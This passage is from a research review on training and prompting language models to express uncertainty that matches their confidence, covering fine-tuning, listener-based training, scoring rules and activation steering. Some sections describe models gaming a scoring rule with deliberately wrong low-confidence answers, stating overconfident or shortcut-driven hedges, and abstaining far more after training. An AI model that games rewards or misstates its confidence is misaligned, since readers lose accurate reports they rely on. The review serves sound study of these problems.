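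Adding hedges is also safer than rewriting the content if the reader plans to check the answer. "I think he was born in Mostar" gives the reader a specific claim to check. "He was born in Bosnia" is more likely to be true, but it omits the city and the model's uncertainty about it. None of the three studies tested which version helps readers more.

The trained rewriter's results on biographies come closest to a test on rare entities. The rewriter made the biographies' claims more accurate, even though its training data contained no biographies. The dataset includes a frequency figure for each subject, which would let the researchers check whether the rewriter makes claims vaguer for obscure people than for famous ones, and whether it does so enough, but they report only the overall result.

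## Can a model be trained to hedge when it is unsure?

Training can make a model's hedges match its confidence more closely, and in one small test it led people to accept fewer wrong answers. It also makes some models abstain far more often, or hedge answers that they would give every time they were asked. Most of the evidence comes from small open models. Several of the studies use PopQA, but none gives separate results for famous and obscure subjects.

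The systems in the last section used a separate component to add the hedge. To train a model to hedge on its own, developers need some signal of how doubtful each answer is. The training methods differ mainly in where that signal comes from.

### Learning from the model's own consistency

Eikema and colleagues trained models on PopQA to hedge in line with their intrinsic confidence. They used 5,654 questions about the creators of works and about people's birthplaces and occupations, and kept another 932 for testing. Their method has five steps:

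1. The model answers each question ten times.
2. Software splits each answer into separate claims. The researchers skipped this step for PopQA, where at least 98% of the answers made only one claim.
3. A small model compares each answer with the other nine. The share that don't contradict it is the model's confidence in that answer.
4. A table based on psychology research converts the confidence into a phrase, from "impossible" (0 to 0.1) to "certain" (above 0.9).
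5. Another language model writes the phrase into the answer.

The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on the rewritten answers, with a balanced mix of confidence levels.

Suppose the question is where Zijah Sokolović was born, and the ten answers name four cities (the counts are invented):

| City | Answers | Agreement with the other nine | Sentence used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
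| Sarajevo | 4 | 3 of 9 (0.33) | "It is somewhat doubtful that he was born in Sarajevo." |
| Mostar | 3 | 2 of 9 (0.22) | "It is unlikely that he was born in Mostar." |
| Banja Luka | 2 | 1 of 9 (0.11) | "It is almost impossible that he was born in Banja Luka." |
| Zenica | 1 | 0 of 9 (0) | "It is impossible that he was born in Zenica." |

No step in the training uses the correct answer. Sarajevo is correct, but it is still marked "somewhat doubtful" because the model usually names another city. The training is meant to change how the model words each answer without changing how often it names each city.

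The table gives the faithfulness scores (cMFG) on the test questions. The trained models received a plain prompt, so their hedges were unelicited.

| | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo2 7B | OLMo2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, plain prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Before training, asked to hedge | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| After training, phrase within the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| After training, phrase added at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

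OLMo2 13B's score of 0.78 indicates that its hedges follow its confidence, because the same mix of phrases assigned to answers at random would have scored about 0.63 (taking the midpoint of each phrase's range as its decisiveness). The score isn't convincing by itself, since a model that put the same half-sure hedge on every answer would get 0.75, but OLMo2 13B used the full range of phrases. It did nearly as well on two sets of questions it hadn't trained on, scoring 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA.

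Accuracy fell slightly. On PopQA, the share of answers containing the correct name went from 23.6% to 21.9%. This version's largest drop was on Natural Questions, from 44.7% to 41.4%.

One test question was who directed *Two of Us*. Before training, OLMo2 13B named Bruce Beresford without hedging. When asked to hedge, it named John Henderson "according to IMDb", although it had no access to IMDb. After training, it replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." In further attempts, it named Roger Michell, David Burrows and Penny Marshall, all with strong hedges. The model had no settled answer, and its wording after training made that clear.

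### Odd phrases and needless hedges

The wording is strange, though. On the PopQA test, 34% of the trained model's answers contained "impossible" and another 20% "almost impossible". A reader who asks for a birthplace and gets "It is impossible that he was born in Zenica" will take it as a firm denial. cMFG doesn't penalise this, because a decisiveness of 0 is the right score for an answer that no other attempt supports. A list running from "highly improbable" to "definite" scored 0.80, so the method doesn't depend on "impossible". "I don't know, but one guess is Zenica" would be more natural than either wording.

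About 10% of the answers became less faithful after training. The largest drops were on questions where the model's confidence was high, so the main fault in these answers was too much hedging. Some of the losses may be minor, because if a model gives the same answer every time, a flat statement scores 1 and "very likely" still scores about 0.85. But only 1.8% of all answers contained "certain", so readers could see needless hedges on famous subjects. The researchers could check this by sorting their results by page views.

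It is a worse problem when the model repeats the same error. If a model wrongly names Mostar as a man's birthplace all ten times, the method produces the training sentence "It is certain that he was born in Mostar", which states the error more firmly than the model originally did. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prevent confident errors. Most of the confident errors that Huang and colleagues found were consistent in this way.

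### An earlier method based on self-assessment

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, also fine-tuned models on their own hedged answers, but used a different signal. They asked Google's Gemini 1.0 models whether each of their answers was true or false, and calculated:

confidence = P("true") ÷ (P("true") + P("false"))

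They corrected these scores using questions with known answers, much as Yeh and colleagues later did. Their goal was therefore linguistic calibration, whereas Eikema and colleagues aimed for faithfulness.

After fine-tuning, the models' hedges were well calibrated on new questions from the same two datasets, TriviaQA and AmbigQA. Calibration was best when the hedge came after the answer, perhaps because the model could then take the answer into account. Eikema and colleagues found that hedges within the sentence worked better than phrases at the end. The two studies used different models and measures, so the best position for a hedge remains unclear.

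The method relies on the model's ability to judge its own answers. Chaudhry and colleagues had also planned to train on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, but they left it out because the models' self-assessments were poor even after correction. They didn't check whether the models judged their answers about obscure subjects any better.

### Learning from a listener

Another approach is to train a model on how its answers affect a listener. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) did this with a simulated listener. A "speaker" model, Mistral-7B, gave ten replies to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. A second copy of Mistral-7B, the listener, then accepted or rejected each reply. The answer in each reply was replaced with a placeholder, so the listener had to rely on how sure the reply sounded.

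The researchers ranked the possible outcomes as follows:

| Rank | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Best (tied) | The answer is right and the listener accepts it, or it is wrong and the listener rejects it |
| Middle | The answer is right, but the listener rejects it |
| Worst | The answer is wrong, but the listener accepts it |

They turned these rankings into about 14,000 pairs, each with two replies to the same question, and then used direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the better reply in each pair. If two replies both placed Sokolović in Mostar, the training would favour one that said "I'm really not sure" over one that claimed to remember reading it.

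The table shows how well the listener's acceptance separated right answers from wrong ones on new TriviaQA questions. The "chat" models had already received further training to follow instructions.

| | AUROC before | AUROC after | Abstained before | Abstained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.8% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.72 | 13.2% | 35.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 12.9% | 32.8% |
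| Llama 3 8B chat | 0.59 | 0.72 | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3 70B chat | 0.61 | 0.70 | 2.3% | 4.6% |

The first three models abstained much more often after training, even though the training replies included no abstentions. Some of their improvement in AUROC may come from these extra abstentions rather than from better hedges. The two Llama chat models are better evidence about wording, because they improved while still answering more than 90% of the questions.

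Part of the improvement came from taking the listener into account. When the researchers ignored the listener and trained the first three models only to prefer right answers to wrong ones, their average AUROC was 0.62, compared with 0.75 for the full method.

### LACIE's test with people

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then showed people Mistral-7B's replies to 100 of the questions, from before and after training. Participants treated the replies as coming from a teammate in a trivia game. The researchers left out questions a participant could already answer. The totals below come from the published counts.

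| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

People accepted about half as many errors from the trained model and almost as many right answers. This is the desired result, but it comes from only five people, and abstentions may explain much of it. If the trained model abstained in a quarter of its replies, as in the automatic test, about 20 of the 78 replies were abstentions. People would have easily rejected those, which could account for all 15 of the errors that were no longer accepted.

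The training also affected the content and tone of the answers. The model added more details when it was right, and was sometimes rude. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered correctly, gave its confidence as 100% and added the explanation "Pearl Harbor. Duh." It also failed some questions it had answered correctly before the training. For example, it had correctly named a Diana Ross single, but afterwards it replied that it wasn't familiar with her work.

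### Why honesty can earn the highest reward

LACIE's listener only accepts or rejects a reply. A finer signal would also reward the model for how closely its stated confidence matches its chance of being right. This requires a **proper scoring rule**, which gives an honest probability the best score on average.

The logarithmic score is one example. If a model says that its answer has a probability *q* of being right, it scores ln(*q*) when it is right and ln(1 − *q*) when it is wrong. If the true probability is *p*, its average score is:

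average score = *p* × ln(*q*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *q*)

The slope of this formula with respect to *q* is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). It is positive when *q* is below *p*, zero when they are equal, and negative when *q* is above *p*. The average score is therefore highest when the model reports *p*.

Suppose that a model's answer of "Mostar" has a 30% chance of being right:

| Stated probability | Average score |
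|---|---|
| 10% | −0.76 |
| 30% | −0.61 |
| 50% | −0.69 |
| 90% | −1.64 |

Some rewards that look sensible encourage overconfidence. Suppose a model states its confidence *q* in an answer, then gains *q* points if the answer is right and loses *q* if it is wrong. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the average score is (2*p* − 1) × *q*, so the model does best by claiming complete certainty whenever *p* is above 0.5. It would firmly state an answer that had only a 60% chance of being right.

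A proper scoring rule can still favor wrong answers if the model chooses its answer as well as its stated confidence. Under the logarithmic score, a model that gives an answer with a 60% chance of being right and honestly reports 60% confidence averages −0.67. If it instead gives an answer with a 1% chance of being right and reports 1%, it averages −0.06, which is higher. The model would therefore score best by giving obviously wrong answers and reporting almost no confidence in them, so the reward must also include credit for correct answers.

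To apply the rule to words, a developer needs a reader who turns each phrase into a probability. The word list used by Duan and colleagues puts "I think" at 0.63. At that value, using "I think" for the 30% answer about Mostar would earn an average reward of −0.83. A flat statement would earn −2.11 if readers took it to mean 95%. A stronger hedge would earn more than either.

### Rewarding what a reader learns

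Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, applied this idea to whole paragraphs. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated predictions about related questions. For example, someone might read a paragraph on Sokolović's life and then estimate the chances that he was born in Sarajevo, Mostar or elsewhere.

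The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer:

reward = ln(reader's probability for the correct answer)

If the correct birthplace is Sarajevo and the paragraph leads the reader to give it a 60% chance, the reward is −0.51. If the paragraph instead states without hedging that he was born in Mostar, and the reader gives Sarajevo only a 2% chance, the reward is −3.91. The model also gains little by disowning a wrong answer, because "He was probably not born in Zenica" does little to help a reader predict Sarajevo.

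Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. They first turned quiz questions into requests for a paragraph and had the model write many versions of each paragraph. Another model combined the versions into a single paragraph that included how often each claim had appeared. If 90% of the versions named the band Alt-J and 5% named Blur, the combined paragraph would present Alt-J as very likely and Blur as a remote possibility. They then fine-tuned Llama on the combined paragraphs so that it would produce enough statements of confidence for the second stage.

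In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote new paragraphs and received the reward described above. It could express confidence with a phrase such as "I am certain that" or a number, as in "I estimate a 30% chance of".

In evaluations by both people and language models, the trained model was much better calibrated than versions of Llama trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions, and to biographies, which the model had not been trained on. Biographies are a promising way to test hedging about obscure people, since a long text contains many details that a model could get wrong.

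The definition depends on the reader. A paragraph that leads one reader to a good prediction may mislead another who interprets "I believe" differently. Numbers are less ambiguous, which is a reason to allow them alongside hedges.

### Does ordinary reward training help?

Rewarding a model only for correct answers gives it no credit for a well-placed hedge. *MetaFaith* reports scores for Tülu 3 8B after fine-tuning on examples, then after training on preferences, and finally after reinforcement learning on answers that software can check. Averaged over ten datasets, with the best request to hedge for each, cMFG rose from 0.52 to 0.53 and then 0.55. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning may help models follow requests to express uncertainty.

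This is weak evidence, because the increase is small and doesn't hold on PopQA. The three versions scored 0.58, 0.60 and 0.54 there with the best request, and 0.54, 0.50 and 0.46 without one. The later stages didn't teach the model to hedge on PopQA without being asked.

### Getting better hedges from a prompt

Retraining may not always be necessary. *MetaFaith* also tests a method that changes only a model's instructions. The researchers had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the instructions, using three strategies. One told the model being tested to reflect on its confidence before answering, another described it as very good at sensing its own uncertainty, and the last combined that description with examples of hedges. The researchers paired each instruction with a simple request to express uncertainty.

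The combined strategy worked best. To see how much the description contributed, the researchers also tried instructions with only the examples of hedges. These are the cMFG scores on PopQA, taking the better of the two writers in each case:

| | Simple request | Hedge examples only | Examples and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
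| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

About half to three quarters of the improvement remained when the model was not told that it is self-aware, although the paper calls that description crucial. Supplying a wider range of hedges seems to matter at least as much.

These scores are also harder to interpret than those of Eikema and colleagues. None is above the 0.75 that a model would get by attaching the same half-sure hedge to every answer, and the paper gives no breakdown of which hedges the prompted models used on PopQA. Human judges preferred the new responses to those from the simple request 83% of the time, which shows that they liked the wording but not that it helped them spot errors.

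### Adjusting the model's internal state

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, intervened inside the model instead. A language model represents text at each layer as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers collected questions that a model answered with strong hedges or abstentions, and others that it answered firmly. They averaged the activations at the end of the questions in each group, then subtracted the firm group's average from the other group's. The result is a direction, **r**, that points from firm wording towards doubtful wording.

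They could then change how sure the model sounded by adding some of this direction to its activations:

new activations = original activations + α × **r**

A positive α made the answers express more doubt, and a negative α made them more assertive. Both effects appeared in small Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. A direction taken from TriviaQA questions also worked on PopQA, which suggests the direction isn't specific to particular subjects.

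The direction controls how doubtful an answer sounds, but the system also needs to determine how doubtful it should sound. Ji and colleagues used **semantic entropy** for this. They sampled several answers, grouped them by meaning and calculated:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* × ln(*p*)

Here *p* is the share of the probability in each group. If every answer names Sarajevo, the entropy is 0. If half name Sarajevo and half Mostar, it is 0.69, and it rises further with more cities. The aim is to make answers with high entropy sound less certain.

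These results are for PopQA. The figures for hedged errors come from subtracting the paper's rate of confident errors from its overall error rate.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after | Mistral-7B, before | Mistral-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 23.5% | 21.0% | 26.4% | 23.9% |
| Wrong and stated confidently | 33.7% | 21.6% | 58.2% | 26.7% |
| Wrong but hedged | 0% | 1.6% | 0% | 5.8% |
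| Abstained | 42.8% | 55.8% | 15.4% | 43.6% |

Confident errors fell by about a third for Llama and by more than half for Mistral, while each model's share of correct answers fell by only 2.5 percentage points. Very few of the errors became hedged answers, though. Most of the reduction came from abstention, as it may have in LACIE's test with people. When a model abstains on a question about an obscure actor, the reader doesn't get its best guess, even if that guess would be a useful lead.

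Hedging played a larger part on Natural Questions, where Llama was right about twice as often. Its confident errors fell from 40.2% to 26.2%, and nearly half of that reduction came from errors it now hedged. The same adjustment may therefore lead a model to hedge more on subjects it partly knows and abstain more on those it hardly knows, though the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

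The method requires access to a model's activations, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial chatbots.

### When the labels go out of date

A hedge in a training example reflects how confident a particular model was at a particular time. Suppose developers train a model on "It is somewhat doubtful that Sokolović was born in Sarajevo", and the next version is trained on more text about Bosnian theatre and names Sarajevo every time. If they reuse the old example, they will train the new version to hedge about a fact it can reliably recall. Reusing an old example that uses the word "certain" can also make a model sound too confident if its answers have become less consistent.

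Models seldom learn to express doubt from ordinary text, so they need examples of it, but a fixed set of examples becomes outdated as a model's knowledge changes. Yona and colleagues call this the "Bootstrapping Paradox" in their 2026 paper. Training on outdated examples can teach a model to express doubt it doesn't have, or confidence it shouldn't have. Kang and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this, since examples of "I don't know" helped only when they matched the questions that the model couldn't answer.

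The problem can arise between training stages of a single model. Eikema and colleagues started from versions of Tülu 3 and OLMo2 that had been fine-tuned on examples but hadn't gone through the later stages. In the Tülu 3 series that Huang and colleagues tested, confident errors more than tripled during those stages. Hedges matched to the earlier version would then be too cautious for the later one, judged by how consistently the later one answers. Training with reward models that penalise hedges might also remove them. Eikema and colleagues didn't test whether their hedges would persist through the later stages.

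The simplest solution is to train the model to hedge as the last step, and to make new training examples for each version of the model. Eikema and colleagues took 15 hours to produce the examples and about two and a half hours to fine-tune a model, on a single high-end processor. That is little computing time for a model of 13 billion parameters and one set of questions, but the time needed grows with the size of the model, the range of subjects and the number of updates.

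Labels based on correctness may transfer to other models better than labels based on consistency. In LACIE, the training replies all came from Mistral-7B, yet the Llama 3 models also improved. A wrong answer is wrong whichever model gives it, so another model should also sound doubtful when giving it. Consistency labels depend on how often a particular model would repeat the answer, which is specific to that model.

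Reinforcement learning avoids much of the problem during training because it rewards what the current version of the model writes. *MetaFaith*'s instructions contain no labels for particular questions, so none need updating. The direction used by Ji and colleagues is specific to one model's activations, so developers would have to extract it again after retraining. This requires only a set of questions sorted by how firmly the new version answers them.

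## Is it enough to hedge whenever the subject is obscure?

Developers could have a model hedge every answer about an obscure subject and no others, instead of training it to hedge when it is unsure. This rule would catch many errors, because models are wrong more often about obscure subjects. But it would also hedge every correct answer about an obscure subject and leave every error about a famous one unhedged. Hedging according to the model's confidence avoids some of these mistakes, though it misses errors that the model makes consistently.

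### Three policies on 100 questions

In this invented example, a model answers 50 questions about famous people and 50 about obscure ones. A fact counts as known if the model's answer is right, and confidence counts as high if most of the model's answers agree when it is asked the same question repeatedly.

| | Questions | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous person, known fact | 40 | 36 | 4 |
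| Famous person, unknown fact | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Obscure person, known fact | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Obscure person, unknown fact | 35 | 10 | 25 |

Three policies would then give these results:

| | Hedge on every obscure name | Hedge on low confidence | Abstain on low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers kept | 55 of 55 | 55 of 55 | 46 of 55 |
| Errors flagged or withheld | 35 of 45 | 31 of 45 | 31 of 45 |
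| Needless hedges | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| Errors stated without a hedge | 10 | 14 | 14 |

Hedging on every obscure name flags four more errors than hedging when confidence is low, but it also produces six more needless hedges. Either policy could be better if the numbers were slightly different.

The two policies differ more in how much a reader can learn from the wording of answers about obscure people. If all 50 answers are hedged, the reader can't tell which 15 are right. If the model hedges when its confidence is low, 20 of the 50 are unhedged. Half of those are right, as are 5 of the 30 hedged ones. Unhedged answers are then more likely to be right than hedged ones, but they are still wrong half the time, compared with 10% of the time for famous people.

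A fixed cut-off for rarity also becomes less useful as models improve. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled about 60% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages (it had encoded 94.5% of the facts and directly recalled 63.3% of those). If the model in the example knew 30 of the 50 obscure facts, hedging on every obscure name would produce 30 needless hedges and flag only 20 errors.

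### The case for rarity as a cue

Checking a subject's rarity takes little compute. A program can look up the subject's page views before the model writes anything, whereas measuring the model's intrinsic confidence usually requires many repeated answers.

In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide when a model should search for a document before answering, using information from outside the model such as page views and question type. They tested the classifiers with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six datasets. The page-view classifier needed one call to the model per question, while the methods based on the model's uncertainty needed between 1.2 and 2 on average.

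The researchers report that outside information matched the uncertainty methods in accuracy. On Natural Questions, using page views to decide when to search gave 49.8% correct answers, compared with 50.2% to 51.2% for the uncertainty methods. But searching every time gave 49.6%, and the page-view classifier searched for 92% of the questions. It searched for at least 84% on five of the six datasets. On TriviaQA, it searched for only 15% and did slightly worse than a model that never searched. The classifier seems to have learned mainly whether searching helps on a given dataset, rather than which questions need it.

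*When to Retrieve* (2024) reports a similar result on PopQA. The best popularity cut-off for Llama 2 7B triggered a search on 99.86% of the questions. A hedging rule with that cut-off would put a warning on almost every answer, so the warnings wouldn't help readers decide which answers to check. But the researchers chose the cut-off to get the most from searching, so a good cut-off for hedging could be stricter.

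A more direct comparison comes from *Popular but Wrong*, in which Ni and colleagues used popularity to judge whether an answer was right. These are the shares of answers judged correctly, averaged over six models and three datasets:

| Information used | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Popularity of the question's subject | 64.5% |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 77.1% |
| Both of these | 77.9% |
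| Co-occurrence of the subject and the model's answer | 79.0% |
| Co-occurrence and token probability | 82.6% |

The subject's popularity was a better predictor than a coin toss, which would score 50%, but a worse one than the model's own probabilities. Combining it with those probabilities improved the score by less than one percentage point. Popularity scored lowest, at 55%, on basketball players, the least popular subjects in the study.

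Co-occurrence, the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the model's answer, was more useful. A program can compute it without knowing the correct answer. If a model says Sokolović was born in Mostar, the program counts the articles that mention both. But a system that can find those articles could also read them, and might do better to look up his birthplace.

### Knowing the name but not the fact

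A model can recognise a name without knowing much about the person. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models with between 1.5 and 11 billion parameters on famous, obscure and invented names. In all four models, activations measured before the model began to answer separated famous names from obscure ones with an AUROC of at least 0.96.

Recognizing a name did not make a model's answers reliable. Of 42 famous Polish athletes, the smallest model met a fairly lenient standard of accuracy for 6 and the largest for 33. If the smallest model had hedged only on unfamiliar names, its answers about the other 36 would have gone unhedged. Separating right answers about famous athletes from wrong ones was also much harder with the same kinds of measurement.

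The models' recognition of names rarely led to a hedge or refusal. Brzezinka collected 2,520 answers about athletes without asking for hedges, 840 for each type of name. A language model classed two as refusals and one as hedged. This is close to a count of unprompted hedges by popularity, which is otherwise missing, and it shows no meaningful increase for obscure athletes. However, the "hedged" label covered evasive replies, so an answer like "I think he is a footballer" may have counted as a direct statement.

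### A hedged guess or no answer?

A model with a usable sense of its own confidence can abstain when confidence is low or give a hedged guess. Yona and colleagues argue for the hedged guess in their 2026 paper. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. Since its confidence is the same for every answer, the model can't use it to pick out the correct ones, and must withhold all 100 to avoid the 40 errors. Hedging lets it give the 60 correct answers, each with a warning.

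One simulation shows how large the loss from abstaining can be. It assigned almost perfectly calibrated confidence scores to 25,000 imaginary answers, so the loss came only from the overlap between the scores of right and wrong answers (an AUROC of 0.71).

For every 100 questions, the imaginary model starts with 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones. To get down to 5 wrong answers, it has to withhold 39 of the right ones, or 52%. The resulting 5% error rate is a share of all the questions asked, including those left unanswered. Of the 41 answers that remain, 5 (about 12%) are wrong. Under the paper's score formulas, reducing the error rate among the remaining answers to 5% would mean withholding about 97% of the right answers.

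If the model hedged the same 59 answers instead of withholding them, readers would also get 39 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, all with a warning. About two thirds would be right, so a mild hedge would suit them better than "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The benefit depends on readers treating a hedged answer as something to check. If they reject nearly all hedged answers, as Marvin's players did with strong hedges, they lose almost as many correct answers as they would if the model abstained.

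The simulated AUROC is realistic. Yona and colleagues report values of 0.70 to 0.85 from earlier work on factual questions, and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini's biographies, which they consider closest to questions about rare facts. They estimate that abstaining would withhold fewer than 5% of right answers only when AUROC reaches about 0.95.

The paper reserves the word "hallucination" for errors stated with confidence. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) also treats confident errors as more dangerous, because a reader gets no cue to check them. On its own, this definition would let a model eliminate hallucinations by hedging everything. Yona and colleagues rule that out by requiring each hedge to match the model's confidence in that answer. A model that hedges on every obscure name fails this requirement whenever it gives the same answer every time it is asked.

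### Objections to hedged guesses

Readers may prefer decisive answers and take constant hedging as a sign of incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal covers factual claims rather than creative writing, and that a model can flag a single date or line of code without hedging the whole response. Such hedges would be less intrusive, but people may still not accept them. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw "I'm not sure" were less willing to use the system again.

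The style of a hedge may affect how much people like it. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, report that human judges preferred their system's hedges to those of the strongest competing method in 96% of comparisons, on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. Because the judges compared hedges with other hedges, this doesn't show whether people would choose a hedged answer over an unhedged one.

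Others may argue that the choice between guessing and abstaining is temporary, because researchers could find an internal signal that separates true answers from false ones. Yona and colleagues support the search but doubt that a single truth signal exists for all rare facts. Confidence signals, however, are already available.

Later work gives some support to their doubts. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten fairly small models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics not in the training set.

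Much of this apparent ability to recognise errors reflected the model's consistency, meaning how strongly it favoured a single option. On medical topics outside its training set, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with its accuracy and 0.94 with its consistency. When it kept choosing the same wrong option, it often predicted that it would be right. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, its predictions followed accuracy almost perfectly. Across all the models and datasets, predictions tracked accuracy less and consistency more as questions became less like those in training.

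These consistent errors are the hardest problem for hedged guesses. Yona and colleagues call them "honest mistakes" and accept that only more knowledge will fix them. The invented example has 14 of them, and they remain unflagged whether the model hedges or abstains when its confidence is low.

Rarity could help, because 10 of the 14 missed errors are about obscure people. A model that hedged whenever the person was obscure or its confidence was low would flag 41 of the 45 errors, with 19 needless hedges. It could limit the harm from needless hedges by using a mild hedge for consistent answers about obscure people and a strong one for inconsistent answers. The mild hedge would improve calibration but reduce faithfulness.

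The evidence so far suggests that combining the two cues would help only modestly. Ni and colleagues gained less than a point by adding the subject's popularity to token probability, and Marina and colleagues found that combining outside information with uncertainty measures did no better than using outside information alone.

### Learning the rule by accident

A model might learn to hedge on obscure names even if nobody intends it to. Yona and colleagues warn that in training, a model could learn the style of honest uncertainty through a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions a rare entity. Its hedging would then depend on the name rather than on how uncertain it is.

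This could easily go unnoticed in ordinary scores. In the invented example, hedging on every obscure name gives the same result as hedging on low confidence for 70 of the 100 questions. The other 30 are 10 low-confidence answers about famous people and 20 high-confidence answers about obscure ones. A test set made up mostly of famous subjects the model knows and obscure ones it doesn't would contain even fewer such cases.

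A small model trained on Classical Chinese gives an example of hedging copied as style. In the texts it learned from, officials often say "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed answer. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports that the model expressed uncertainty more often on questions like those in its training text (8.3%) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%). The researchers call the result suggestive, because the seven versions they compared all came from a single training run.

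The choice of training signal can discourage a model from hedging on every obscure subject. Liu and colleagues had a model give a confidence score for each sentence it wrote, then rewarded it when the scores matched how consistent its current answers were. A model that lowered its score for every rare name would lose reward whenever its answers about that name agreed with each other.

The model also predicted how well its scores would match. The researchers compared this prediction with the actual match:

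Z = 1 − (predicted match − actual match)²

For responses with an above-average match, the method multiplied the advantage on this measure by 1 + Z, so the model learned most from good responses whose quality it had also judged correctly. The method worked on a range of datasets after training on just one. However, a separate language model turned the scores into hedges, so the study doesn't show that a model can learn to choose its own hedges this way.

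### Telling the shortcut from self-knowledge

The simplest test is to ask a model for several facts about the same person. Suppose it always gives the same occupation for an obscure actor but names a different birthplace each time. It will hedge both answers equally if it hedges because the name is rare, but only the birthplace if it responds to its own uncertainty. Nobody appears to have run this test on the wording of answers.

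The test needs to control for the type of question. A model could learn that its answers about birthplaces are usually wrong and hedge all of them, regardless of whether it can answer correctly about a particular person. Researchers would therefore need to include some people whose birthplace the model gets right but whose occupation it gets wrong, and others for whom the reverse is true.

Research on predicting errors shows why this control matters. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) used only a small program that represents the text of a question to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer it correctly. The program had almost no factual knowledge and no information about Llama, yet its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. Much of what looks like self-knowledge may therefore come from the question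 alone, as it did with BlenderBot's calibrator.

When Seo and colleagues tested the small program on topics it hadn't been trained on, its AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58 on the dataset where it had done best. The AUROC of a predictor that read Llama's internal state fell from 0.89 to 0.70. The gap of 12 or 13 points between the two on new topics suggests that Llama's internal state contains some information about its errors that the question doesn't.

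Another test is to check whether a model's signal predicts that model's errors better than a different model's signal does. It should if the signal reflects what that model has learned. If the signal reflects only how rare or difficult a subject is, the two signals should work about equally well.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a version of this test with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B on academic multiple-choice questions. After training, each model predicted the other's errors about as well as the other predicted its own. The paper concludes that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness.

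Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, thought that such a comparison could hide real self-knowledge. Their three small models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a signal that predicted one model's errors also predicted another's well. On the full sets of questions, a model's own internal state predicted its errors little or no better than another model's did.

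They then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own state now predicted its errors about 5% better than the best outside model did, for all three models and all three factual datasets. It had no such advantage in mathematics. Models therefore have some private information about their factual errors, but it is limited, since predictions were much less accurate on these questions than on the full sets.

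Both cross-model studies trained predictors of correctness and didn't examine the hedges in ordinary answers. The same comparison would work for hedges. Researchers could choose obscure subjects on which two models differ in what they know, and check whether each model hedges more on only the questions it gets wrong itself or also on those the other model gets wrong. The LACIE results give a reason to try this, since training on Mistral-7B's replies also improved the Llama 3 models. The Llama models may have learned either to express their own doubts or to recognize which kinds of question tend to be hard for any model.
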